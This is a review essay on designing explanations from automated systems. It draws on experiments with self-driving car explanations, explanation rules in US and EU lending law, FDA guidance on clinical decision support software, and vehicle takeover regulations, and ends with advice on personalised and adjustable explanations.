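Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people in the United States videos of simulated drives, each 10 to 30 seconds long. The scenarios ranged from parallel parking to a pedestrian jumping into the road. Each participant saw nine scenarios three times. The car drove identically each time, but its explanation, which was both spoken and written on the dashboard, changed. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the three versions were:

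- Correct: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- Wrong about why: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- Wrong about what and why: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

After each video, participants rated the car from 0 to 10 on three measures and chose whether they would rely on it or take control themselves. The table gives the averages for 24 scenarios, after the researchers removed three in which the car had driven imperfectly.

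| Outcome | Correct | Wrong about why | Wrong about what and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences between versions were highly significant. Wrong explanations lowered participants' confidence in the driving even though the driving never changed. This surprised Kaufman and colleagues, but the reaction was reasonable, because a car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian may not recognize what is in front of it, and one successful stop doesn't prove that it will stop next time. The inference would be weaker if a separate program wrote the explanations, but a passenger can't know whether one did.

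Kaufman and colleagues advise designers to get the "what" (the action) right before the "why" (the reason). They argue that a car turning into traffic can hurt someone, unlike a wrong reason for a turn. The average ratings don't clearly support this order. Getting only the reason wrong lowered comfort by 1.11 points, and getting the action wrong as well lowered it by another 0.77, though the second error may have had less effect because ratings were already low. No version had a wrong action and a correct reason, so the experiment can't show which error is worse.

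The study also had no version without an explanation, so while a wrong explanation is clearly worse than a correct one, it is unclear whether it is worse than none. Participants could compare the three versions of each drive, which probably made the errors more noticeable than they would be on a single trip.

### How danger and difficulty changed the effect of an error

Kaufman and colleagues measured danger by asking participants to rate the risk of harm in each situation from 0 to 10. Participants also answered a similar question about how difficult the driving was. They answered both questions only after watching the video with the correct explanation, and the researchers averaged the answers for each scenario. The question about harm didn't specify who might be harmed, so a high score could reflect fear for the passenger or a pedestrian.

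In more dangerous scenarios, people were less comfortable relying on the car, less willing to do so and less confident in its driving. With difficulty held constant, each extra point of harm was associated with a drop of 0.43 points in comfort, 0.22 in confidence and 0.74 in reliance (on a scale where 10 means everyone would rely on the car). One participant reported taking control in riskier situations "even if the AV did a good job navigating".

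Harm had no significant direct association with how satisfied people were with the explanation. They seem to have judged the explanation mainly by whether it was correct, and the car by the harm that could result.

Difficulty was significantly related only to reliance, and in the opposite direction. Reliance was 0.60 points higher for each extra point of difficulty. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people doubt their own ability in difficult situations and would rather let the car handle them. However, harm and difficulty were strongly correlated (*r* = 0.69), so their separate effects are hard to estimate from 24 scenarios.

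Explanations that were wrong only about the reason for the car's action reduced comfort less when the situation was more harmful, the opposite of what one might expect. Such an error lowered comfort by about 1.08 points on average. Each extra point of harm reduced this loss by 0.43 points, and each extra point of difficulty increased it by 0.26. When the explanation was wrong about both what the car was doing and why, neither harm nor difficulty significantly changed the loss of comfort.

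The smaller loss in dangerous scenarios apparently reflects that people were less comfortable there to begin with. The 0.43-point drop in comfort for each point of harm seems to refer to videos with a correct explanation. If so, the smaller loss offsets that drop when the reason is wrong (−0.43 + 0.43 = 0), leaving people about equally uneasy in safe and dangerous situations.

The errors may also have differed in seriousness, because the researchers wrote a separate wrong reason for each scenario. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist, for example, matters little if the car brakes anyway. If the wrong reasons in dangerous scenarios happened to be closer to the truth, danger would appear to reduce their effect. The statistical tests probably also overstate the certainty of these results, because they have over 5,000 degrees of freedom although harm and difficulty varied across only 24 scenarios.

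The abstract's statement that potential harm made errors worse refers to a different kind of harm. Some of the explanations that got the action wrong announced one that would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out. These explanations lowered satisfaction by a further 0.46 points and confidence by a further 0.45. They also lowered comfort by a further 0.38 points, but this effect was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07). An announcement of a dangerous manoeuvre can therefore alarm people even on a quiet road.

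The participants' average age was 23.6, nearly three quarters were women, and many were students who took part for course credit. A more important limitation is that they watched videos and were not in danger. A person watching a video can prefer to take control without having to grab a steering wheel, and may feel less fear when a child steps off the kerb. Her judgements may therefore differ from how she would react if she could be hurt.

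### Reassuring words in an emergency

If danger changes what people want from an explanation, a car might need to speak differently in an emergency. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, tested this with 270 people aged 18 to 70. Each person was randomly assigned to videos of a car following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking in an emergency. Everyone saw three versions of their scenario:

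- The version without an explanation only announced the car's status or decision.
- The rational version also gave the reason in neutral language.
- The affective version gave the same reason and added soothing, empathetic words.

The affective explanation scored highest on emotional experience, 0.18 points above the rational one on a five-point scale and 0.37 above no explanation. Both explanations also lowered perceived risk compared with no explanation, by 0.34 points for the affective one and 0.25 for the rational one, but the difference between these effects was not significant. Wording had no significant effect on satisfaction with the explanation or on willingness to use a self-driving car.

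Making people feel safer is not always desirable, because a soothing voice could reassure a passenger even when the car is handling the situation badly. The study did not include such a case.

Satisfaction depended on the scenario instead. It was 0.31 points higher for emergency braking than for following another car, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign that people want more transparency when the risk is high. But participants did not rate the emergency as riskier than the other scenarios (*p* = 0.907), and changing lanes raised satisfaction almost as much (0.24 points). A simpler reason may be that emergency braking and lane changes are worth explaining, while there is little to explain when a car keeps following another. This could also be why Kaufman and colleagues found no link between harm and satisfaction, since nearly all their scenarios included an event to explain.

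The most important result for designers is that wording and scenario did not interact significantly on any of the five measures, meaning there was no significant evidence that the effect of wording depended on the scenario. Suppose soothing words improve people's mood by 0.2 points both on a calm drive and in an emergency. People may feel worse overall in the emergency, but the soothing version is still better in both cases, so the carmaker needs only one style.

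A self-driving car needs a different style of explanation in danger only if the style that works better on a calm drive works worse in an emergency. For example, soothing words might please people on a calm drive and irritate them in an emergency. A finding that people react differently to danger doesn't show such a reversal, and neither does a change in the size of one style's advantage. If soothing words added 0.1 points on a calm drive and 0.5 in an emergency, they would matter more in the emergency, but the carmaker would still use them in both.

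Jin and colleagues found no evidence of such a reversal, but they may have missed one. The interaction came closest to significance for emotional experience (*p* = 0.086). Their analysis also seems to have treated each person's three ratings as if they came from three people, which usually makes it harder to detect differences between styles. Because the emergency didn't feel riskier to participants, the experiment provides little evidence about how wording works when people are frightened.

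People use different words to explain different driving situations. *X-Blocks* (2026) sorted human explanations of driving into 32 categories and found vocabulary specific to each kind of situation, but only a limited set of sentence patterns. These findings describe how people explain driving, though, and passengers may not prefer a car that talks the same way.

### "How" and "why" messages for drivers

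Research on what a car should tell its driver is older than today's robotaxis. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put 64 students in a driving simulator. The students steered, but the car braked automatically to avoid collisions. A quarter of them heard no message when it did. The others heard one of three:

- A "how" message: "Car is braking."
- A "why" message: "Obstacle ahead."
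- A combined message: "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead."

Koo and colleagues' "how" corresponds to the "what" in Kaufman and colleagues' study. Students who heard only the "how" message drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Koo and colleagues suggest that the message made them feel the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering. Students who heard the combined message ran over the edge only 1.06 times on average, but they also felt the most anxious, annoyed and frustrated. Those who heard only the "why" message felt best.

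Koo and colleagues blame cognitive load, since the combined message gives the driver two things to think about at once, but they didn't measure it. The better driving is also evidence against simple overload, which should have made steering harder. The extra words may have been unpleasant but useful, or simply annoying after several repetitions.

The evidence is modest, because only 16 people heard each message and only one of the six measures of safe driving showed a significant effect. The result for feelings is also less certain than reported. The paper gives *p* < 0.001, but its test statistic (*F* = 5.90 with 1 and 60 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.02.

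Koo and colleagues recommend the combined message for critical situations and the "why" message for others. This is another claim about an interaction, and their experiment couldn't test it because the car gave its messages only when a collision was imminent.

In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang reports a later simulator study with 39 people. Drivers preferred more information but may have responded more slowly to hazards when they received it. In the earlier study, by contrast, drivers disliked a longer message that went with safer steering. Neither result supports choosing messages by asking drivers which they like best.

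### How much time a car has to explain itself

A message also takes time to hear. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" lasts 2.8 seconds and "Obstacle ahead" lasts 0.8. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) reports a simulator experiment in which drivers were warned 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds ahead that they had to take back control before roadworks. The longer message would take up 70% of the shortest warning time, and the driver would still have to look up, understand the road and brake.

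The timing of a self-driving car's explanations can affect passengers' trust, even though passengers don't have to brake. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) gave 32 people four simulated rides in a car that did all the driving. On one ride the car explained its actions seven seconds in advance, on another it explained them within a second afterwards, and on a third it gave no explanation. On the remaining ride it explained what it planned to do and asked for permission.

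People trusted the car most when it explained itself in advance. Averaged over the rides with an explanation before or after the action, trust was about the same as on the ride with none, and the difference was not significant. Neither mental workload, measured with the raw NASA-TLX, nor anxiety differed significantly between the four rides. Workload was low overall, at 3.5 out of 20, so a good explanation could do little to reduce it.

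The rides differed in their events as well as in the timing of the explanations. According to the paper's list, the car warned in advance about an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car. On the ride with explanations afterwards, it dealt with a police car on the hard shoulder, a road hazard and a truck that stopped abruptly. The truck's sudden stop could explain some of the difference in trust.

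A car often can't give seven seconds' notice in the most dangerous situations. At 50 km/h it covers about 97 metres in that time. If a child runs into the road 20 metres ahead, the car will reach the child in 1.4 seconds unless it brakes, which is barely enough time to say "child ahead". Advance explanations suit roadworks and traffic jams, but in an emergency the car has to act first. Du and colleagues' result can't show that a late explanation is useless in an emergency, because the realistic alternative is no explanation.

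### When passengers want the car to speak

Constant explanations can be a burden, so researchers have studied when explanations matter most. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, collected explanations for 1,103 driving videos and ratings of how necessary an explanation was. According to the summary in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), people favoured explanations in emergencies and near-crashes.

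Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested the idea in real cars, using mixed reality to show passengers visual explanations. The display was always on for some passengers and came on only in risky traffic for others. Showing what the car had detected, even without giving reasons, increased passengers' trust and made them feel safer without adding cognitive burden. The researchers conclude more cautiously that the level of risk could be used to decide when to show explanations, particularly if passengers are overwhelmed.

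In *TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), researchers recorded when passengers wanted an explanation while riding in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. Data on the car's movements and the passengers' bodies were the most useful for predicting this. Danger on the road may therefore not be the best signal that passengers want an explanation, since a sudden jolt may make someone ask why even if nothing dangerous has happened.

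In the most detailed recent experiment, *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), 41 people took simulated car rides in a virtual reality headset. Participants watched the road, did a phone task with regular breaks, or watched a video on the phone without breaks. One version of the car announced every event immediately. The selective version announced events immediately, after 20 seconds or not at all, according to rules the researchers had set in advance.

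The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, first for the car that always spoke and then for the one that spoke selectively. Higher scores are better for appropriateness and usefulness but worse for interruption.

| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective car | Appropriateness | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.66 → 4.46 | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
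| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 4.37 → 4.61 | 3.90 → 1.63 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Spoke immediately | 6.05 → 6.07 | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.93 |
| Later arrival | Phone task with breaks | Waited | 4.17 → 5.20 | 4.02 → 2.56 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Waited | 4.05 → 5.00 | 4.34 → 2.51 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 3.68 → 5.20 | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |

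People found it more appropriate and less disruptive when the car waited to give news about the arrival time or the drop-off point, and the message stayed about as useful. Silence was clearly more appropriate only for the slight slowdown. When a pedestrian crossed, leaving out the message lowered usefulness by 2.32 points, the largest drop in the table, even though passengers were looking straight at the road.

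The interviews suggest why people valued a message about something they could already see. One participant said that hearing about the emergency vehicle "confirms that the car noticed the event too". Another wanted only "a short acknowledgment". If so, passengers in a consequential situation need evidence that the car has detected the hazard, and two words may be enough. This would also explain why Kaufman and colleagues' participants reacted so strongly when the car named the wrong obstacle.

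Hamid and colleagues also measured participants' pupils while they watched the road. Pupils widened more when the car stayed silent. For the pedestrian, they widened by 0.16 millimetres when the car was silent and narrowed by 0.06 millimetres when it spoke. The researchers take the widening as a sign that passengers remained responsive to the event. It could also mean that passengers were more alarmed or had to work harder to understand the situation, since pupils react to both arousal and effort.

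People did not trust the selective car more overall (4.96, compared with 4.95). Those who already trusted self-driving cars preferred fewer explanations, while more sceptical people wanted more. A nervous passenger may therefore want an announcement in a situation where a regular customer would rather not be interrupted.

These results support adapting the timing of messages to the situation more strongly than adapting their style. But the effects of the event and the car's response are hard to separate, because each event came with only one activity and one selective response. Both cars also made the same announcement about the emergency vehicle at the same moment, yet people found it more disruptive from the selective car, perhaps because they had got used to quiet. All participants were aged 19 to 30, and as in the other simulator studies, no real pedestrians were at risk.

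*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes another design, in which a language model triggers an explanation only if the car clearly goes against the passenger's request for a safety reason, for instance by slowing down after she has asked it to go faster. Her request is what Miller calls the foil, so the car doesn't have to guess what she expected. The language model ignores objects more than 50 metres away. At 50 km/h the car would cover that distance in 3.6 seconds, so such an explanation could rarely come seven seconds in advance. The rule could also leave a passenger without the confirmation that Hamid and colleagues' participants valued. For example, if she has asked for a gentle ride, the car wouldn't explain why it slowed smoothly for a pedestrian, because slowing smoothly is consistent with her request.

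## Explanation design in lending, medicine and driving

The time available for explanations and the legal requirements differ across lending, medicine and driving. A US bank has up to 30 days to tell an applicant that it has refused a loan. A doctor may have a few minutes to check an AI's advice, and when a car brakes for a child, there is about a second to explain why. By law, lenders must give applicants reasons, makers of medical software can avoid some regulation if doctors can check its advice, and carmakers must make clear to drivers when to take over.

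### Reasons for refusal under US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, sex and other characteristics, and Regulation B sets out what they must do to comply. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender that refuses credit must normally send a written "adverse action notice" within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender can give its specific reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, it has another 30 days to answer, so she could wait up to 120 days after applying to learn them.

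A lender that refuses a loan must give its principal reasons. It could not simply tell Dana, the invented applicant, that she had failed to reach a qualifying score. However, the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The letter could say "length of employment" without mentioning that eight months was too short. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

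Lenders must name factors that they actually scored, even if an applicant can't see the connection with repaying a loan. The CFPB gives the age of a car as an example. Lenders can select the principal reasons in several ways. One accepted method picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Another uses the average for all applicants. The table applies both methods to Dana, using invented averages.

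| Factor | Dana's points | Average of people who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 34 | 40 | 6 | 42 | 8 |
| Credit score | 64 | 66 | 2 | 69 | 5 |
| Time in job | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 16 |

Income is the main reason under the first method, and time in the job is the main reason under the second. A letter citing income might lead Dana to look for better pay, while one citing time in the job might lead her to stay where she is. Her bank can avoid the problem by listing all three factors, but a bank whose AI uses hundreds of inputs has to choose which ones to list. Neither method is designed to find the factor that an applicant could most easily change.

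If an AI and a loan officer both assess an application, the bank must give reasons from the stage that the applicant failed. If Dana had passed the AI's scoring but an officer had then refused her after reading her file, the bank would have to give the officer's reasons. A chart of the AI's scores would explain the wrong decision. If her file had gone to the officer because her score was borderline, the bank would have to give reasons from both stages.

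Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a bank that used a credit score to disclose the score and up to four or five factors that lowered it. The bank must still give its reasons for the refusal, so an applicant may get two lists in one letter and have to work out how they are related. A designer could reduce this extraneous load by putting the score factors under "credit score" in the list of reasons.

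### The withdrawn guidance on AI

The CFPB published two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) covers credit decisions based on complex algorithms. *Circular 2023-03* (CFPB, 2023) describes the notices as a tool for detecting discrimination and for teaching people how to improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes. It also tells lenders not to rely on the checklist of reasons in the CFPB's sample forms if those reasons do not accurately describe why the AI refused someone.

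On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 circular (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*) and the 2023 circular (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). The withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

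Lenders who use AI still have to give accurate and specific reasons, because that duty comes from Regulation B, not the circulars. A bank that ticks "insufficient income" when its AI mainly used something else would still fail to name the factors it scored. However, the Bureau's explicit statement that AI is no exception is gone.

A later rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, changed Regulation B itself. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, lists three major changes, none of them to the notices. One is the Bureau's position that the Act does not cover practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. An applicant who discovers such a practice from her refusal letter may now have less chance of challenging it under the Act.

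### Intelligible reasons in the European Union

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The dispute reached the EU's highest court, which summarized its ruling in *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). The customer had asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

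An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose its mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to each of the customer's factors and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's, so that the customer could check the result.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in an automated decision, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the company's system doesn't excuse it from explaining. The court reasoned that people have a right to contest decisions made solely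 by automated means, and can't use it properly without understanding the reasons.

The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell someone to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but a single counterfactual would probably fall short because it leaves out the other data used. A list of the data the company used, with the change to each item that would have reversed the decision, would fit the ruling better.

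A company that considers part of this information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. EU countries cannot make a blanket rule that excludes trade secrets from the right.

The ruling requires companies to explain more about a decision than Regulation B does, since an American lender can name a factor without saying how it affected the outcome. But an American lender has to contact the applicant about a refusal, while the right in the Austrian case applies only if the person makes a request. Companies normally have one month to answer such requests under the GDPR.

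### The right to explanation in the EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to ask for a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when a company or public body bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must significantly affect the person, who must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

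The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one. It should matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision with an AI's help, because the GDPR right in the Austrian case concerns solely automated decisions. The right will rarely help patients or passengers, because the list of uses it refers to includes emergency triage but not ordinary diagnosis, and self-driving cars mostly fall under separate vehicle rules.

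It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for listed uses such as credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so on a literal reading it could already apply. But it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. If the classification rules also start in December 2027, Article 86 would cover no systems before then.

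### A refusal letter for Dana

An invented letter could combine what American and European law ask for:

> We have refused your loan. You scored 102 points and needed 110. We used your income ($34,000), your credit score (640) and your time in your current job (eight months). An income of $42,000, a credit score of 720 or 16 more months in this job would each have been enough on its own. If you change jobs, your time in the job restarts at zero. Our rules may change, so we can't promise a later approval. If any of these facts is wrong, or you want a person to review the decision, you can contact us.

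A real American notice would also need the bank's address, a statement about discrimination and the name of the agency that supervises the bank. If there were more than a few inputs, the bank would have to list the main ones in the letter and the rest on another page.

The law determines the list of factors. The targets have some support from experiments in which people imagined being refused and valued explanations they could act on. The letter doesn't advise Dana to find a better-paid job, because participants in Singh and colleagues' experiment found such advice condescending. The warning about changing jobs follows from how the bank's rule works, and the offer of a review by a person is based on a judgement about fairness. These experiments don't show whether three targets are better than one.

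Before sending such letters, the bank should put each altered application through its system to check that the outcome really changes. It should then test the wording on people whom it has refused. They could read the letter and choose which of these steps would get Dana the loan:

- She takes a new job that pays $42,000.
- She stays in her job for another 16 months.
- She asks for a smaller loan.

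Only the second would work under the bank's rule. If a bank asked applicants only how clear they found the letter, it would miss these misunderstandings.

Loan officers need a different version, which includes factors that an applicant can't change, because these may expose a fault in the AI.

### When doctors can review the basis for advice

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and these can include software. Since 2016 the law has exempted some software that gives doctors advice. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the exemption. It isn't binding, but it tells developers how the agency understands the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

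- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It lets her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

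Because of the first condition, an AI that reads chest X-rays or breast scans is a device however well it explains its output. Software that advises patients is also a device. A language model that suggests medicines to a doctor might qualify for the exemption. In FDA's public briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official confirmed that such software may meet the fourth condition if it lets the doctor review the basis for its suggestions well enough.

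For this review, the FDA recommends plain-language information about whom the software is for, what data it needs, how its developers built it and how well it performed in clinical studies. The doctor should be able to see whether the patients in those studies resembled hers and what information about her patient the software lacks, such as a test result. To avoid overloading her, the agency advises developers to use a layered explanation, which puts the information that matters most for the decision first and makes further detail available.

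A doctor who can review the basis for advice may not do so, or may be convinced by bad reasons, as many medical students were in Khanna and colleagues' experiment. A developer could follow the recommendations closely and still produce software that misleads doctors.

The third condition favours a list of options over a single answer. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the remaining conditions. Lists leave doctors free to choose, but may not make patients safer. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists were much more likely to follow wrong advice when it came at the top of a list of five diseases. That experiment involved scans, which the exemption doesn't cover, so it is only indirect evidence about advice on medicines.

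### Time-critical medical decisions

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the FDA thinks a doctor is unlikely to have time to review its reasons. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, therefore counts as a device even if it comes with an excellent explanation. The alarm is still allowed, but its developer has to satisfy the agency's rules for devices instead of relying on the doctor to catch mistakes.

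The guidance separates time pressure from stakes, so software used when a patient's life is at stake can be treated differently depending on whether there is time to think. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant, if a doctor uses it to plan ahead and it meets the other conditions. It does intend to regulate software that predicts deaths in hospital from nearly live measurements so that staff can act at once.

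The boundary between them is vague. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours fails the condition, but the official at the briefing added that not every prediction about that period does. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has still not explained when a decision is "time critical".

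The FDA also argues that urgency makes people more likely to over-rely on automated suggestions, a tendency known as automation bias. This is plausible because checking takes time, but the guidance supports it with only one conference paper, from 2004. If the agency is right, a longer explanation won't make an urgent warning safer. Hospitals would do better to test how often the warning is wrong and agree in advance what staff should do when it sounds.

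### A message for a doctor

For a decision that can wait, a doctor might see this invented message about a patient who has had a heart attack:

> The options to consider are a higher dose of the current cholesterol medicine or a second medicine, because the patient's LDL cholesterol is 130 mg/dL, above the target in the linked guideline. We don't know whether the patient takes the current tablets as prescribed, and there is no recent liver test on file. Further information includes the guideline, how we tested this software, and which patients we did not test it on.

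The order and the line about missing information follow the FDA's recommendations. The last line also addresses a complaint from the epilepsy physicians in Liedeker and colleagues' study that they knew too little about how reliable the AI was. The claim that naming a gap will make doctors think again is a judgement, and doctors might skip the line once they have seen it many times.

The developer therefore has to test the message on cases where the advice is wrong. The FDA may ask for evidence from usability tests, though it doesn't recommend a particular kind of test. A useful test would compare doctors who see only the advice with doctors who also see the explanation, and report the results for right and wrong advice separately.

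Such a test needs many cases of wrong advice. Suppose doctors accept wrong advice 30% of the time without an explanation, and the developer wants to know whether the explanation raises this to 40%. A common rule of thumb gives the number of decisions needed in each group as

*n* ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* the difference between them. This provides an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level of 0.05. Here it gives 16 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.01, or 364 decisions on wrong advice per group. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the developer would need about 3,640 ordinary cases in each group.

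Making the advice wrong in half the cases would reduce this to 728. However, doctors might notice the errors and become more careful than they would be at work. The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent, so the developer would need more decisions if each doctor decided many cases.

### Messages to drivers and passengers

Vehicle rules are mainly about telling a driver what to do. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed on motorways while the driver stays ready to take over. When the driver needs to take over, the system must show a picture of hands on a steering wheel and add a sound or vibration. Explanatory text is optional. The warning must become stronger within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts to bring itself to a safe stop, normally at least ten seconds after the first warning. For an automatic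 emergency manoeuvre, a visual signal is enough.

Under the regulation, carmakers can choose whether to give a reason. Since the driver may have only ten seconds, the instruction should come first and any reason later.

When a fully self-driving car brakes in front of someone, it could tell its passenger:

> Braking for a pedestrian.

The spoken explanation takes about 1.6 seconds, so the car must give it while braking rather than before. Experiments with videos and simulators support naming the pedestrian, because people valued confirmation that the car had detected a hazard and lost confidence when it named the wrong one. There is no good evidence yet on whether a soothing tone is better or worse in real danger, so leaving it out is a judgement call.

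A car may detect something in its way without being able to identify it reliably. If it can't tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, "Braking for someone ahead" would be safer than a guess. This suggestion is also a judgement, because the experiments compared correct explanations with wrong ones, not with vague ones. Passengers may find a vague message reassuringly honest, or they may wonder why the car can't identify what is ahead.

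Before release, the carmaker should check how often the messages name the right hazard by comparing them with recordings of the road. It should also test them in simulated drives, including some with mistakes, some with sudden braking and some without any message. The test should measure how quickly and safely drivers take over, as well as how they feel about the message.

### Personalised and adjustable explanations

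Ahn and Alikhani conclude from their survey that no style suits everyone, and they recommend explanations that adapt to the user, particularly in chatbots. They imagine Jane, a retired woman of 67 whose bank has refused her a loan for home repairs. She wonders whether her age was the reason and asks a chatbot on the bank's website. Their advice has three parts:

- The system should fit the explanation to what the user knows and needs. It can ask her, or infer this from data if it explains the inference and lets her correct it.
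- Users should be able to click on part of an explanation to ask what a factor means or why it matters.
- Users should be able to choose between simple and detailed versions, or versions that emphasize clarity, trustworthiness or privacy.

Six participants wrote that an explanation should not sound "cold or sarcastic", and Ahn and Alikhani recommend a polite, conversational tone.

This advice is reasonable given how much preferences varied in the survey, but the survey didn't test it. Participants ranked fixed texts and had no chatbot, buttons or settings. Asking users what they want has more support than inferring it, because age and decision-making style barely affected which explanations people preferred. Inference also requires personal data, and 15 participants were unhappy about the use of demographic data. One wrote that "[the] data they collect on me makes me distrust the system."

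A more serious objection is that people may prefer explanations that leave them with wrong beliefs. Participants in the loan scenario liked explanations that named the factors they already thought decisive. If Dana believes that only income matters, a system that has learned her preferences might show her only that she needed an income of $42,000. This would be true, but if she changed jobs to earn that much, the bank would refuse her again.

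Ahn and Alikhani use the clickable questions to address this danger. But someone who is sure that only income matters has little reason to click on anything else, and many participants in Chan's experiment skipped explanations altogether. A bank therefore shouldn't make applicants click a button to see a principal reason for its decision.

Tailoring explanations to users' preferences could also increase overreliance. A system that learned from the ratings in Kayser and colleagues' experiment would show doctors more written explanations, the kind that misled them most.

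Designers can try to prevent overreliance by making people think before they accept an answer, or by showing them reasons for several outcomes. Ahn and Alikhani warn that this adds cognitive load, especially for people who prefer to decide intuitively, and suggest adapting the load to each person's engagement. But the least engaged people may need the check most, which matters particularly when someone else bears the consequences. A doctor who turns off the line about missing tests puts a patient at risk, whereas Dana takes the risk herself if she skips the details of her own refusal.

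A sensible compromise is to give everyone the same core explanation and let users adjust the rest. For Dana, the core would be the decision, the main reasons and the warning about changing jobs. She could choose to see how the bank calculates points or what lowered her credit score. The doctor could open or close the guideline but not hide what information is missing. Passengers could ask the car to announce fewer slowdowns, but drivers could not turn off requests to take over. Deciding what users can adjust requires a judgement about who should bear which risks, so it can't be based on preference surveys alone.

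A bank could test personalisation by asking applicants what they think decides a loan, then randomly giving them either a standard or a personalised letter. If applicants who start with a wrong belief like the personalised letter better but choose the wrong next step more often, the bank should send the standard one.
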